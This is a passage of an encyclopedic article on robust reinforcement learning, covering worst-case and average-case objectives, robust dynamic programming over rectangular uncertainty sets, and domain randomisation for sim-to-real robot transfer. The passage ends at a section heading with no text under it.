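# Robust reinforcement learning under environment uncertainty: worst-case policy optimisation and its benchmarks

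## Environment uncertainty and the worst-case objective

Robust reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that looks for control policies, or rules for choosing actions, that perform well in every environment of a specified set. In ordinary RL, a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The resulting policy is fitted to one environment. Robust RL is used when the policy has to work in a different environment, usually one that nobody could describe exactly beforehand.

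Robots are the usual example. Suppose an engineer trains a walking policy in a simulator, where the robot weighs 10 kg and the floor has moderate friction, then copies it to a real robot that weighs 11 kg and walks on a slippery floor. The policy was not trained under either condition, and a gait that relies on grip may make the robot fall. Roboticists call this mismatch between simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap. Training on the real robot would avoid it, but Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, point out that this takes time, requires hardware maintenance and raises safety problems. They also note that an accurate simulator may become inaccurate as robots wear and replacement parts change their weight.

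The same problem arises without a simulator. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers a planner who estimates the probabilities governing a system's behaviour from a finite record of past observations. The best policy for the estimated probabilities is not guaranteed to do well under the true ones, even when the two are close.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) distinguishes robustness, which means maintaining performance without further training, from resilience, which means recovering through continued learning after the environment changes.

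### The model and its terms

The standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states and a transition kernel. The kernel, also called the dynamics, gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the walking robot, a state lists the positions and velocities of the body parts, an action sets the torque at each joint, and the reward grows with forward progress. The Markov assumption is that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

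A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also use the states and actions that came before. Running a policy under a kernel $P$ produces a stream of rewards, and their sum is the return. Grand-Clément works with the expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

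where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Other authors sum the rewards of an episode of fixed length without discounting, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, do.

A robust MDP replaces the single kernel of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of kernels, any of which may be the true one. The nominal environment is the reference member of the set, with every parameter at its default value. For the planner with a finite record, the set could contain every kernel whose probabilities lie within some margin $\epsilon$ of the estimates, with a wider margin where observations are few. In a simulator, it is more natural to vary physical quantities. Tanabe and colleagues index each environment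 by a parameter $\omega$, which might stand for a mass and a friction coefficient, and let $\omega$ range over a set $\Omega$. Changing $\omega$ then alters the dynamics in many states at once.

### Worst case and average case

The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return that it obtains anywhere in the uncertainty set. Robust RL looks for the policy that makes this number as high as possible:

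$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P).$$

Researchers often read the formula as a game. The designer commits to a policy, and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the environment in which that policy does worst. The adversary is a way of requiring the policy to be judged on every environment in the set, and it need not correspond to a real opponent. The minimum is taken over environments, but the return within each environment is still an expectation, so a policy with a good worst-case return can still do badly in a single episode.

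The average-case objective replaces the minimum with a mean. It requires a probability distribution $\mu$ over the environments and maximises $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[R(\pi,P)]$. Domain randomisation optimises this objective by training a policy in environments drawn at random from the set.

The two can disagree. Suppose a walking robot may meet low, normal or high friction, and a designer has to choose between two policies with these expected returns:

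| | Low friction | Normal friction | High friction | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 200 | 900 | 1000 | 700 | 200 |
| Policy B | 500 | 550 | 600 | 550 | 500 |

With equal weights, A has the higher average return, 700 to 550, but B has the higher worst-case return, 500 to 200. A designer who looked only at the nominal environment, normal friction, would also choose A and would never learn that it performs poorly on a slippery floor. Choosing B gives up 350 points of return under normal friction to gain 300 on the slippery floor.

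Both comparisons depend on the designer's choices. The average depends on the weights. If low friction has probability $q$ and the other two environments share the rest equally, A has the higher average only while $q$ is below 5/9. The worst case depends on which environments are in the set, not on their weights. Removing low friction changes the robust choice from B to A, even though the policies themselves are unchanged. A then has both the higher average, 950 against 575, and the better worst case, 900 against 550.

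Adding environments to a set can never raise a policy's worst-case return, because the minimum is taken over more environments. A very wide set therefore tends to produce cautious policies, and Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson describe the solutions of robust MDPs as very conservative when the set is large. A narrow set leaves out conditions that the robot may meet, and the worst-case return does not guarantee performance in those conditions. Because a worst-case score depends on the set, it is hard to interpret without knowing the set, so benchmarks for robust RL fix the parameter ranges in advance.

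Data can sometimes justify the boundary of the uncertainty set. Suppose a statistical procedure builds the set from observations and captures the true kernel with probability at least 95%. Grand-Clément points out that the robust policy's return under the true kernel is then at least the computed worst-case value with at least the same probability. Whenever the set contains the true kernel, the true return cannot fall below the minimum over the set. If a robot's designer guesses the range of floor friction, no such probability is available, and the guarantee depends on the guessed range containing the true friction.

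Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson tie the choice of objective to how critical the application is. The options range from the expected return, weighted by how often each configuration occurs, to the return in the worst configuration. Their example is a controller that has to stabilise aircraft of different shapes and masses in varying weather. A warehouse robot that sometimes drops a parcel could reasonably use the average, but for an aircraft, a good average does not make up for a crash in one configuration.

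The worst-case criterion is much older than deep learning. Abraham Wald's maximin model, which ranks decisions by their worst outcome, entered decision theory around the middle of the twentieth century, and robust optimisation grew from it into a separate discipline in the 1970s. Robust control developed alongside, as engineers sought controllers that tolerate errors in the model of the machine. Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave and dates the field's active period from the mid-2000s, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published their treatments. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the term "robust RL" to Morimoto and Doya, who wanted learning to account for disturbed inputs as well as modelling errors. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) drew directly on control theory, using a classical example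 by John Doyle to show that RL from partial observations can yield a controller with poor robustness margins, meaning that it tolerates little error in the model. Adding random disturbances at the system's input during training improved the margins but somewhat reduced performance.

### Environments that stay fixed and environments that change

An uncertainty set defines which environments are possible, but not whether the environment can change while the policy is running. Under static uncertainty, the environment is unknown but stays fixed for a whole episode. Tanabe and colleagues give the example of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. Each arm keeps its own parameters, and one controller must work for all of them. Under dynamic uncertainty, the environment may change at every time step, as when a robot walks outdoors in gusty wind and the force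 on its body keeps changing.

For any policy, the dynamic worst case is at least as severe as the static one, because an adversary that can change the environment at every step can also choose one environment and keep it throughout.

A small example of Grand-Clément's shows how much the worst-case return can depend on whether the environment stays fixed. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the process returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains two environments, which differ only in which action is the good one. A stationary policy can do no better than choose at random, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its worst-case return is about 2.37. If the environment stays fixed, a policy with memory can choose at random once, then repeat the action if it was good or switch if it was bad, which raises the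 worst-case return to about 4.29. If the adversary may swap the two environments between visits to the start, the first outcome doesn't help the policy choose later actions, and the best achievable worst-case return is again 2.37.

Under static uncertainty, a policy can therefore do better by identifying its environment during an episode. Many robust RL methods do not exploit this because they train stationary policies. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, following Iyengar, state that the static and dynamic problems have the same solution when policies are stationary and the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that the dynamics at each state, or each state and action, can vary independently of the rest. An uncertain friction coefficient that acts on every step of a walk does not meet this condition, because it changes the dynamics at many states together.

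Which model fits practice is partly an empirical question. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) holds that most practical settings differ from the training environment in unpredictable but fixed ways. Tanabe and colleagues argue similarly that a static model is adequate for slow changes, such as the ageing of a robot arm, because they are negligible within one short episode. A static model does not fit conditions that change during an episode, such as wind or a floor that turns from carpet to wet tile halfway through a walk.

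### Where a disturbance enters

Heavier limbs and a smoother floor change the dynamics, so the same action in the same state has different consequences. Other disturbances do not change the physics. A faulty sensor may report a joint angle five degrees off, so the policy acts on incorrect information about the robot's state. A worn motor may deliver less torque than the policy commanded. The reward signal may also be noisy or biased. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) models these cases with separate components. One alters the state and reward that the agent receives, another alters the action before the environment executes it, and a third changes the environment relative to the nominal one.

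A disturbance of the action that depends only on the current state and the command can be rewritten as a change of dynamics. If a commanded torque comes out 10% weak, for example, the robot responds less to each command, and a modified transition kernel describes that response completely. This rewriting does not work for corrupted observations, because the policy no longer sees the true state. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson note that the problem implicitly becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the state is partly hidden. Grand-Clément describes uncertain rewards as somewhat easier to handle than uncertain transitions. A corrupted reward can mislead training, but it does not affect the behaviour of a finished policy that takes no reward as input.

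Robustness to one disturbance therefore need not carry over to another, and experiments support this. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found RL agents more vulnerable to changes in dynamics and observations than to disturbed actions, which every tested agent withstood to some degree. In the same experiments, methods designed for robustness did not consistently do much better than standard ones.

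### The simulated tasks

Much of the experimental work on robust RL uses MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and touch the ground when motors apply torques to their joints. Researchers can vary masses and friction coefficients to create a family of environments around the nominal one, then measure a policy's performance in each. Six tasks recur, and *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) describes them as follows.

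- Ant is a three-dimensional robot with a torso and four two-part legs, which must move forward by applying torques at eight hinges.
- HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner that earns reward for moving forward and loses it for moving backward, with six torques to control.
- Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a single leg, which must hop forward using three hinges.
- Walker is a two-dimensional figure with two legs and six hinges, which must walk forward.
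- HumanoidStandup starts with a three-dimensional human-like body lying on the ground, and the policy must bring it to its feet and keep it there by setting 17 torques.
- InvertedPendulum is a cart with a pole attached, and the policy must balance the pole by pushing the cart along a line.

The tasks differ greatly in size. At each step, the InvertedPendulum policy takes four numbers as input and outputs one, while the HumanoidStandup policy takes 376 and outputs 17. Each task also has its own reward function, so a return of 1000 in Hopper does not indicate the same level of skill as a return of 1000 in Ant.

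## Robust dynamic programming: exact worst-case planning in small problems

In planning problems with a few hundred or a few thousand states, robust dynamic programming can calculate the policy with the best worst-case return directly, without trial and error. It stores one value for each state, which is impossible for a walking robot in MuJoCo because the robot's positions and velocities vary continuously. The method extends the standard way of solving an ordinary MDP. It works because choosing an action is a one-step problem once the value of each possible next state is known.

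In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) worked out the theory for uncertain transition kernels. The journal version appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* (Iyengar, 2005). Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui independently developed a closely related method in a study of aircraft routing.

### The robust Bellman update

The value $V(s)$ of a state is the discounted return that the planner expects from that state onwards. Let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the set of next-state distributions that the planner considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman update turns one estimate of the values into a new one:

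$$(TV)(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

For each action, the adversary picks the distribution with the lowest expected total. The planner then takes the action for which this total is highest. Without the minimum, the formula is the Bellman update for an ordinary MDP.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a state offers two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The safe action gives no reward and always leads to a state worth 9. At the nominal probabilities, the risky action is worth $1 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10) = 9.1$ and the safe action $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so the planner chooses the risky action. If the adversary can move up to 0.2 of probability between the risky action's two outcomes, it moves the full 0.2 to the state worth 0, and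 the value of the risky action falls to $1 + 0.9 \times (0.7 \times 10) = 7.3$. The safe action is still worth 8.1, so the robust planner chooses it.

The planner switches to the safe action only if the uncertainty set is large enough. Each 0.01 of probability that the adversary moves lowers the value of the risky action by 0.09, so the risky action stays ahead as long as the adversary can move less than 1/9. The switch also depends on assuming that the safe action's transition probabilities are known exactly. If the adversary could also divert 0.2 of the safe action's probability to the state worth 0, the safe action would be worth only 6.48, and the planner would return to the risky one.

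### Why repeated updates converge

The example took the values 10, 9 and 0 as given, but in practice the planner has to find them. Robust value iteration starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the update to every state. It converges because the update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

To see why, let $U$ and $V$ be two guesses, and let $d$ be the largest gap between them at any state. For a fixed action and distribution $p$, replacing $V$ by $U$ changes the expected total by $\gamma\sum_{s'} p(s')[U(s')-V(s')]$. This is $\gamma$ times a weighted average of gaps, which can't exceed the largest gap, so the change is at most $\gamma d$.

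Now suppose the adversary chooses the distribution, and let $p_V$ be the worst one under $V$. The adversary can also choose $p_V$ under $U$, so its minimum under $U$ is no higher than the total that $p_V$ gives under $U$. By the previous step, that total is at most $\gamma d$ above the minimum under $V$. Exchanging $U$ and $V$ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most $\gamma d$.

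The planner's choice adds nothing to the gap. If the worst-case total of every action changes by at most $\gamma d$, the largest of these totals also changes by at most $\gamma d$. Therefore

$$\max_s\big|(TU)(s)-(TV)(s)\big|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s\big|U(s)-V(s)\big|.$$

Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that the update leaves exactly one assignment of values, $V^*$, unchanged, and that value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. After $n$ updates, the largest error is at most $\gamma^n$ times the initial one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 updates reduce the error to less than a tenth. The planner can stop once two successive rounds differ by less than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/(4\gamma)$ at every state, because Iyengar shows that the latest values are then within $\epsilon/4$ of $V^*$.

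The robust Bellman update contracts at the same rate as the ordinary one, so robust planning should need about as many rounds. Iyengar checked this on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Ordinary and robust value iteration both took between 150 and 155 rounds on average. The robust version took nearly twice as long, about 8.8 seconds against 4.7, because every round includes the adversary's minimisation. The gap was wider in larger problems, reaching 650 seconds against 136 with 2,000 states. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary and the code unoptimised, so the round counts are more informative than the times.

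Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also has a robust version. Linear programming, another standard way of solving an MDP, is harder to adapt because its natural robust counterpart is not convex.

### Rectangular sets

Grand-Clément proves that the robust update is a contraction for any compact uncertainty set, so it converges to a fixed point $V^*$. However, $V^*$ may not be the worst-case return, because the update minimises separately in each state. If the uncertainty set does not contain the combination of these separate choices, $V^*$ is the return in an environment that the planner has already ruled out.

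Rectangular sets contain every such combination. A set $\mathcal{P}$ is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of one set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for each state and action,

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a},$$

so that the adversary's choice for one pair of state and action places no limit on its choice for any other. An $s$-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_s\mathcal{P}_s$. The choices in different states remain independent, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. Every $(s,a)$-rectangular set is also $s$-rectangular.

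Iyengar took the idea of rectangularity from work in economics by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, and thought earlier accounts were missing it. Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2002 report contains a robust Bellman recursion, but Iyengar objected that the report did not prove that the recursion gives the worst-case return, a proof that requires some form of rectangularity. He credited them with first showing how to solve the adversary's problem efficiently for sets built from statistical confidence regions.

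The planner can restrict itself to deterministic policies when the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, but it may have to randomise when the set is $s$-rectangular. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first of two actions leads to a rewarding state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, and the adversary chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0, because the adversary can make that action useless. Choosing the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73, guarantees a return of about 0.85. Irrational probabilities can therefore appear even when every number in the problem is rational, which never happens in an ordinary MDP.

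### Why static and dynamic uncertainty give the same value

As the previous section mentioned, static and dynamic uncertainty are equivalent when policies are stationary and the uncertainty set is rectangular. The argument uses the fact that once the planner fixes a stationary policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. It has the same states as the planner's MDP. In state $s$, the adversary's action is to choose a member of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the negative of the planner's reward.

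An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit to a state, so the adversary loses nothing by fixing one member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ for each state. Because the set is rectangular, these choices form a single kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, which a static adversary could also choose. The dynamic worst case is therefore no lower than the static one, and since it can never be higher, the two are equal. Iyengar proved this equality for every stationary policy, not only the optimal one.

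The result does not cover policies with memory. Iyengar remarked that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary, and the example with two environments in the previous section supports this. But a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes shows that if an $s$-rectangular set is compact and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), some stationary policy achieves the best worst-case return of all policies, including those with memory. The set of two environments is $s$-rectangular but not convex. Adding the mixtures would include an environment in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. Memory does not help in that environment, so it would no longer raise the worst-case return.

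### Sets built from distances

A common way to build $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is to start with an estimated distribution $q$ and include every distribution $p$ within a chosen distance of it. The table gives four distance measures and applies each to the worked example's shift from nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3.

| Measure | Definition | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\lvert p(s')-q(s')\rvert$ | 0.20 |
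| Chi-squared | $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-q(s'))^2/q(s')$ | 0.44 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/q(s')\big)$ | 0.15 |
| Wasserstein | Least total of probability moved times distance moved | 0.20 × distance between the two states |

These measures allow the adversary different changes. Under a total-variation limit, the adversary moves probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one, however different the states are. A Wasserstein limit counts moving probability to a more distant state as a larger change, so the planner must first define the distance between any two states, which is easier for positions on a map than for abstract states. Chi-squared and KL limits divide by the nominal probability, so the adversary cannot give any probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero. An accident that never occurred in the data therefore stays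 impossible, whereas a total-variation or Wasserstein limit may allow it.

For several of these sets, Iyengar reduced the adversary's problem to a short calculation. With a chi-squared limit $t$, the lowest expected value is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt{t}$ times the nominal standard deviation, as long as this makes no probability negative. In the example, the next state's value has a nominal mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so with $t = 0.444$ the worst case is $9 - 0.667 \times 3 = 7$, the same as after moving 0.2 of probability. With a KL limit, the worst distribution is usually proportional to $q(s')e^{-v(s')/\beta}$, where $v(s')$ is the value of outcome $s'$, including any reward for reaching it. Every outcome keeps some probability, but some of it shifts from high-value outcomes to low-value ones. The planner then only has to find $\beta$, which it can do by repeatedly halving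 an interval.

KL sets can also be sized using data. Suppose the planner has seen $n$ transitions from a given state and action. For large $n$, $2n$ times the KL distance between the true and estimated distributions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so the planner can calculate the limit needed to include the true distribution with 95% probability. If the example's two outcomes are the only possible ones, a 95% set allows a shift of 0.2 when $n$ is about 12 or 13, although the approximation is rough for so few observations. With 100 observations and the same estimates, the largest shift towards the bad outcome is about 0.06. The risky action is then worth about 8.5 in the worst case, so the planner prefers it again. Iyengar recommended against sets based on the Euclidean or maximum distance, which are popular but have no such statistical basis.

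Iyengar also measured how much return this protection gives up, using random problems in which a planner must decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policies lost roughly 15% of the return under the estimated probabilities, but their worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policies. He suggested that the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states. The robust policies were bound to do at least as well in the worst case, because it was calculated over the same uncertainty set they had been optimised for. The experiment adds estimates of the gain and the loss, but from only three simulation runs.

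A distance can also be a poor description of what might go wrong. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, consider a program that learns to trade from historical prices, which its own orders did not affect. In a live market, a large purchase pushes the price up. A ball around the historical distribution treats all directions alike, so a set large enough to include this upward shift must also include an equally large downward shift, which is implausible after a purchase. They propose elliptic sets instead. Writing $u$ for the change from the nominal distribution, an elliptic set contains every $u$ whose entries sum to zero and which satisfies

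$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert u-u_i\rVert\le\beta .$$

The points $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the foci, and the planner can place them in the direction of the expected shift. One focus at zero gives an ordinary ball, and two foci with Euclidean distance give an ellipse. Ma and Huang derive formulas for the worst member of the set, which are explicit under certain conditions, so the robust update needs no separate search. In single-asset and multi-asset trading tests, they report better Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, than existing methods. They acknowledge that a smaller set reduces the risk of excessive caution but does not eliminate it. The foci change the shape of each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, but the sets are still $(s,a)$-rectangular, so different states remain independent.

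### Without rectangularity, the problem is hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that finding an optimal robust policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. Goyal and Grand-Clément summarise this result in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). An efficient method for all such sets would also efficiently solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when the numbers in it are small.

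Even computing the worst-case return of one given policy can be this hard. Grand-Clément's notes include a proof that turns a routing problem into a robust MDP. The problem is to decide whether a network of one-way roads has a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to its start. Each town becomes a state, the planner has no decisions to make, and the only reward is 1 for each visit to the starting town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities on the roads into each town must sum to 1, as must those on the roads out of it.

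The adversary tries to keep the traveller away from the starting town for as long as possible. The rule on incoming probabilities limits the average time between visits to at most $n$, the number of towns. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is about 2.44 with five towns and $\gamma = 0.9$. The worst-case return equals this bound exactly when the network has a complete tour. Deciding whether a tour exists is NP-hard in general, so computing the worst-case return is too. The difficulty comes from the rule on incoming probabilities, which makes the uncertainty set non-rectangular by tying the adversary's choice in each town to its choices in all the others.

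The hardness result applies to uncertainty sets in general, so particular families of non-rectangular sets may still be easy to solve.

### What rectangularity costs

A planner can always replace a non-rectangular set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The worst-case return over the larger set is a lower bound on the worst-case return over the original set, but the bound may be loose.

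Suppose a delivery robot must cross two bridges in a steady wind. An east wind causes an expected loss of 10 on the first bridge and none on the second, and a west wind does the reverse. The trip would earn 100 in still air, ignoring discounting. The wind keeps one direction for the whole trip, so the robot loses 10 either way and its worst-case return is 90. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the wind separately on each bridge, so it picks east on the first and west on the second, for a loss of 20 and an apparent worst case of 80. If a tunnel has a certain return of 85, a planner using the rectangular set takes the tunnel and gives up 5 points whichever way the wind blows. With ten bridges and a wind that can strike only one of them, the true loss would still be 10, but the rectangular set would give a loss of 100.

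Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of drawing red is 1/3 however many balls are blue, but the number of blue balls affects the probabilities in both steps. A rectangular set allows one number of blue balls for the announcement and another for the final colour. The calculated probability of drawing red is then 1/9 with no blue balls in the first step and 60 in the second, and 1 with those numbers reversed.

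Adjusting the Bellman update to respect the shared parameter does not work, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. The same unknown probability governs two states, and the adversary prefers opposite extremes of it in each. If the process is certain to start in the second state, the planner should always take the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the planner should randomise equally between the second state's two actions, because the adversary can no longer choose the worst parameter for both states. The best behaviour in a state therefore depends on the probabilities of starting in each state, and a method that assigns one value and one best choice to each state cannot express this.

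Independence between states is sometimes realistic. Iyengar compares a road network with a data network. Traffic conditions may well have changed by the time a car returns to the same junction, so it is reasonable to treat the uncertainty as new at each visit. Data return to the same router so quickly that conditions have hardly changed. The MuJoCo tasks are more like the data network, and Zouitine and colleagues describe the parameter sets in their benchmark as non-rectangular.

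### Sets that link states and remain solvable

One way to reduce the conservatism of rectangular sets is to limit the total harm that the adversary can do. In research on coupled uncertainty, the kernel can deviate from its nominal values only a fixed number of times, and memory added to the state keeps track of this limit. In the bridge example, the planner records whether the wind has already caused a loss. The second crossing is safe if it has; otherwise the adversary can still cause a loss of 10 there. The enlarged problem is rectangular, so ordinary robust value iteration gives the correct worst case of 90. A 2016 generalisation called k-rectangularity covers sets in which the choices made so far can leave only $k$ different sets of options for the remaining states. Goyal and Grand-Clément report that such problems can be solved efficiently. The enlarged state space grows with $k$, and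 the resulting policy may depend on the added record, so the method suits cases in which the planner can tell what has already gone wrong.

Goyal and Grand-Clément's own proposal is a factor model, in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. In a common version, each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states, and every transition is a mixture of the factors with known, non-negative weights:

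$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i .$$

One factor might describe movement on a dry floor and another might describe movement on a wet floor, with weights that depend on how wet each part of the building is. The adversary changes the factors, and each change affects many states at once. If the factors can vary independently, the set is $r$-rectangular, and the planner can compute an optimal policy efficiently. For given state values, the worst version of a factor is the one with the lowest expected value. Since no weight is negative, that version is worst in every state, provided rewards do not depend on the next state. The separate minimisations in the Bellman update therefore give the same factors. The two bridges do not fit this model, because no single wind direction is worst on both.

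*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two approaches in $(s+r)$-rectangular sets, which use shared factors in some states and independent choices in the others. These sets strictly generalise both $s$-rectangular and $r$-rectangular sets. According to the paper, an $r$-rectangular set always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas an $s$-rectangular set may not.

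In notes from 2026, Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that preserves both the Bellman recursion and the existence of a single policy that is optimal from every starting point. Factor models avoid this limit by adding structure, such as the restriction on rewards.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shared parameters but drops the worst-case objective. Its transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, with the same weights in every state, so one set of weights could represent the friction of a whole terrain. The method learns from several combinations of rewards and dynamics, then chooses actions for new combinations without further training. On small grid tasks, it reached 93.6% policy accuracy, against 86.7% for an earlier method that allows only the rewards to change. The paper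 also bounds how much performance can fall as the new dynamics move away from those used in training. Nikulski and colleagues consider worst-case analysis overly pessimistic and aim for good expected performance over the set, so their result does not provide the worst-case guarantee that robust dynamic programming was designed to give.

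## Domain randomisation: training for the average environment

Domain randomisation (DR) also trains a policy for good expected performance over a set of environments, but it needs only a simulator with adjustable parameters, not a table of state values or a formula for the transition kernel. It therefore also works for the MuJoCo robots.

The designer chooses which parameters to vary, such as masses and friction coefficients, and gives each one a range. At the start of every episode, the training program draws a value from each range, sets the simulator to those values and runs the current policy. A standard RL algorithm then updates the policy as if all the data came from one environment. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine first, so that random variation around the calibrated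 values is more likely to include the machine's true parameters.

### What the average leaves out

Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the program draws the parameters $\omega$, and let $\theta$ be the adjustable weights of the policy. Because $\mu$ does not depend on the policy,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi_\theta,P_\omega)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta R(\pi_\theta,P_\omega)\big].$$

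An algorithm that follows gradients estimated from random episodes increases the average return, so each environment influences training in proportion to its probability. Suppose a slippery floor appears in 1% of episodes. A change to the gait that lowers the return on that floor by 200 points still raises the average if it adds just over 2 points in every other episode.

Rare combinations of parameters have even less influence. With six independent parameters, a uniform draw puts all six in the least favourable tenth of their ranges about once in a million episodes. If the robot falls only under those conditions, training produces almost no data about the fall, and the average return barely changes.

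### From random images to random physics

Roboticists had varied friction and delays in simulation before Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to camera images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They used supervised learning, not RL, to train a neural network to locate an object on a table, and used its output to guide a robot. Every surface in the training images had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern. The lighting also varied, and up to ten other objects cluttered the table. The camera's position varied within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, its angle by up to 0.1 radians and its field of view by up to 5%. The images did not look like photographs, but the researchers hypothesised that, with enough variation in training, the real world would be just one more variation to the network.

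On 480 real images, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. This was accurate enough for a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with one arm, to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. The error depended heavily on what was randomised. Removing clutter from the training images raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while keeping the camera still during training raised it only to 2.4 cm.

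Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics instead. They trained a policy entirely in MuJoCo to push a puck to a random target on a table with a Fetch arm, and varied 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times. The puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5 and its mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg, while the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg. Most values stayed fixed for an episode, but sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step.

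The average-case objective depends on how parameters are sampled within their ranges, as well as on the ranges themselves. Peng and colleagues drew masses on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws for each arm segment fell below its default mass. A uniform draw from the same range would fall below it only 20% of the time. Uniform sampling would therefore leave the uncertainty set unchanged but put much more weight on heavy arms in the average-case objective.

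The table gives the results on the real arm. The policies with memory used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

| Policy | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomised | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, everything randomised | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomised | 0% | 10 |
| Memory, fixed masses of arm segments | 64% | 22 |
| Memory, fixed puck friction | 48% | 27 |
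| Memory, fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The difference between no successes in 10 attempts and 8 in 12 is hard to attribute to chance. Timing and sensor noise mattered more than the masses, which a designer might not have guessed. Peng and colleagues had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the real joints moved visibly differently from the simulated ones. When they attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction, the best policy still succeeded in 91% of trials.

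### Ranges that widen automatically

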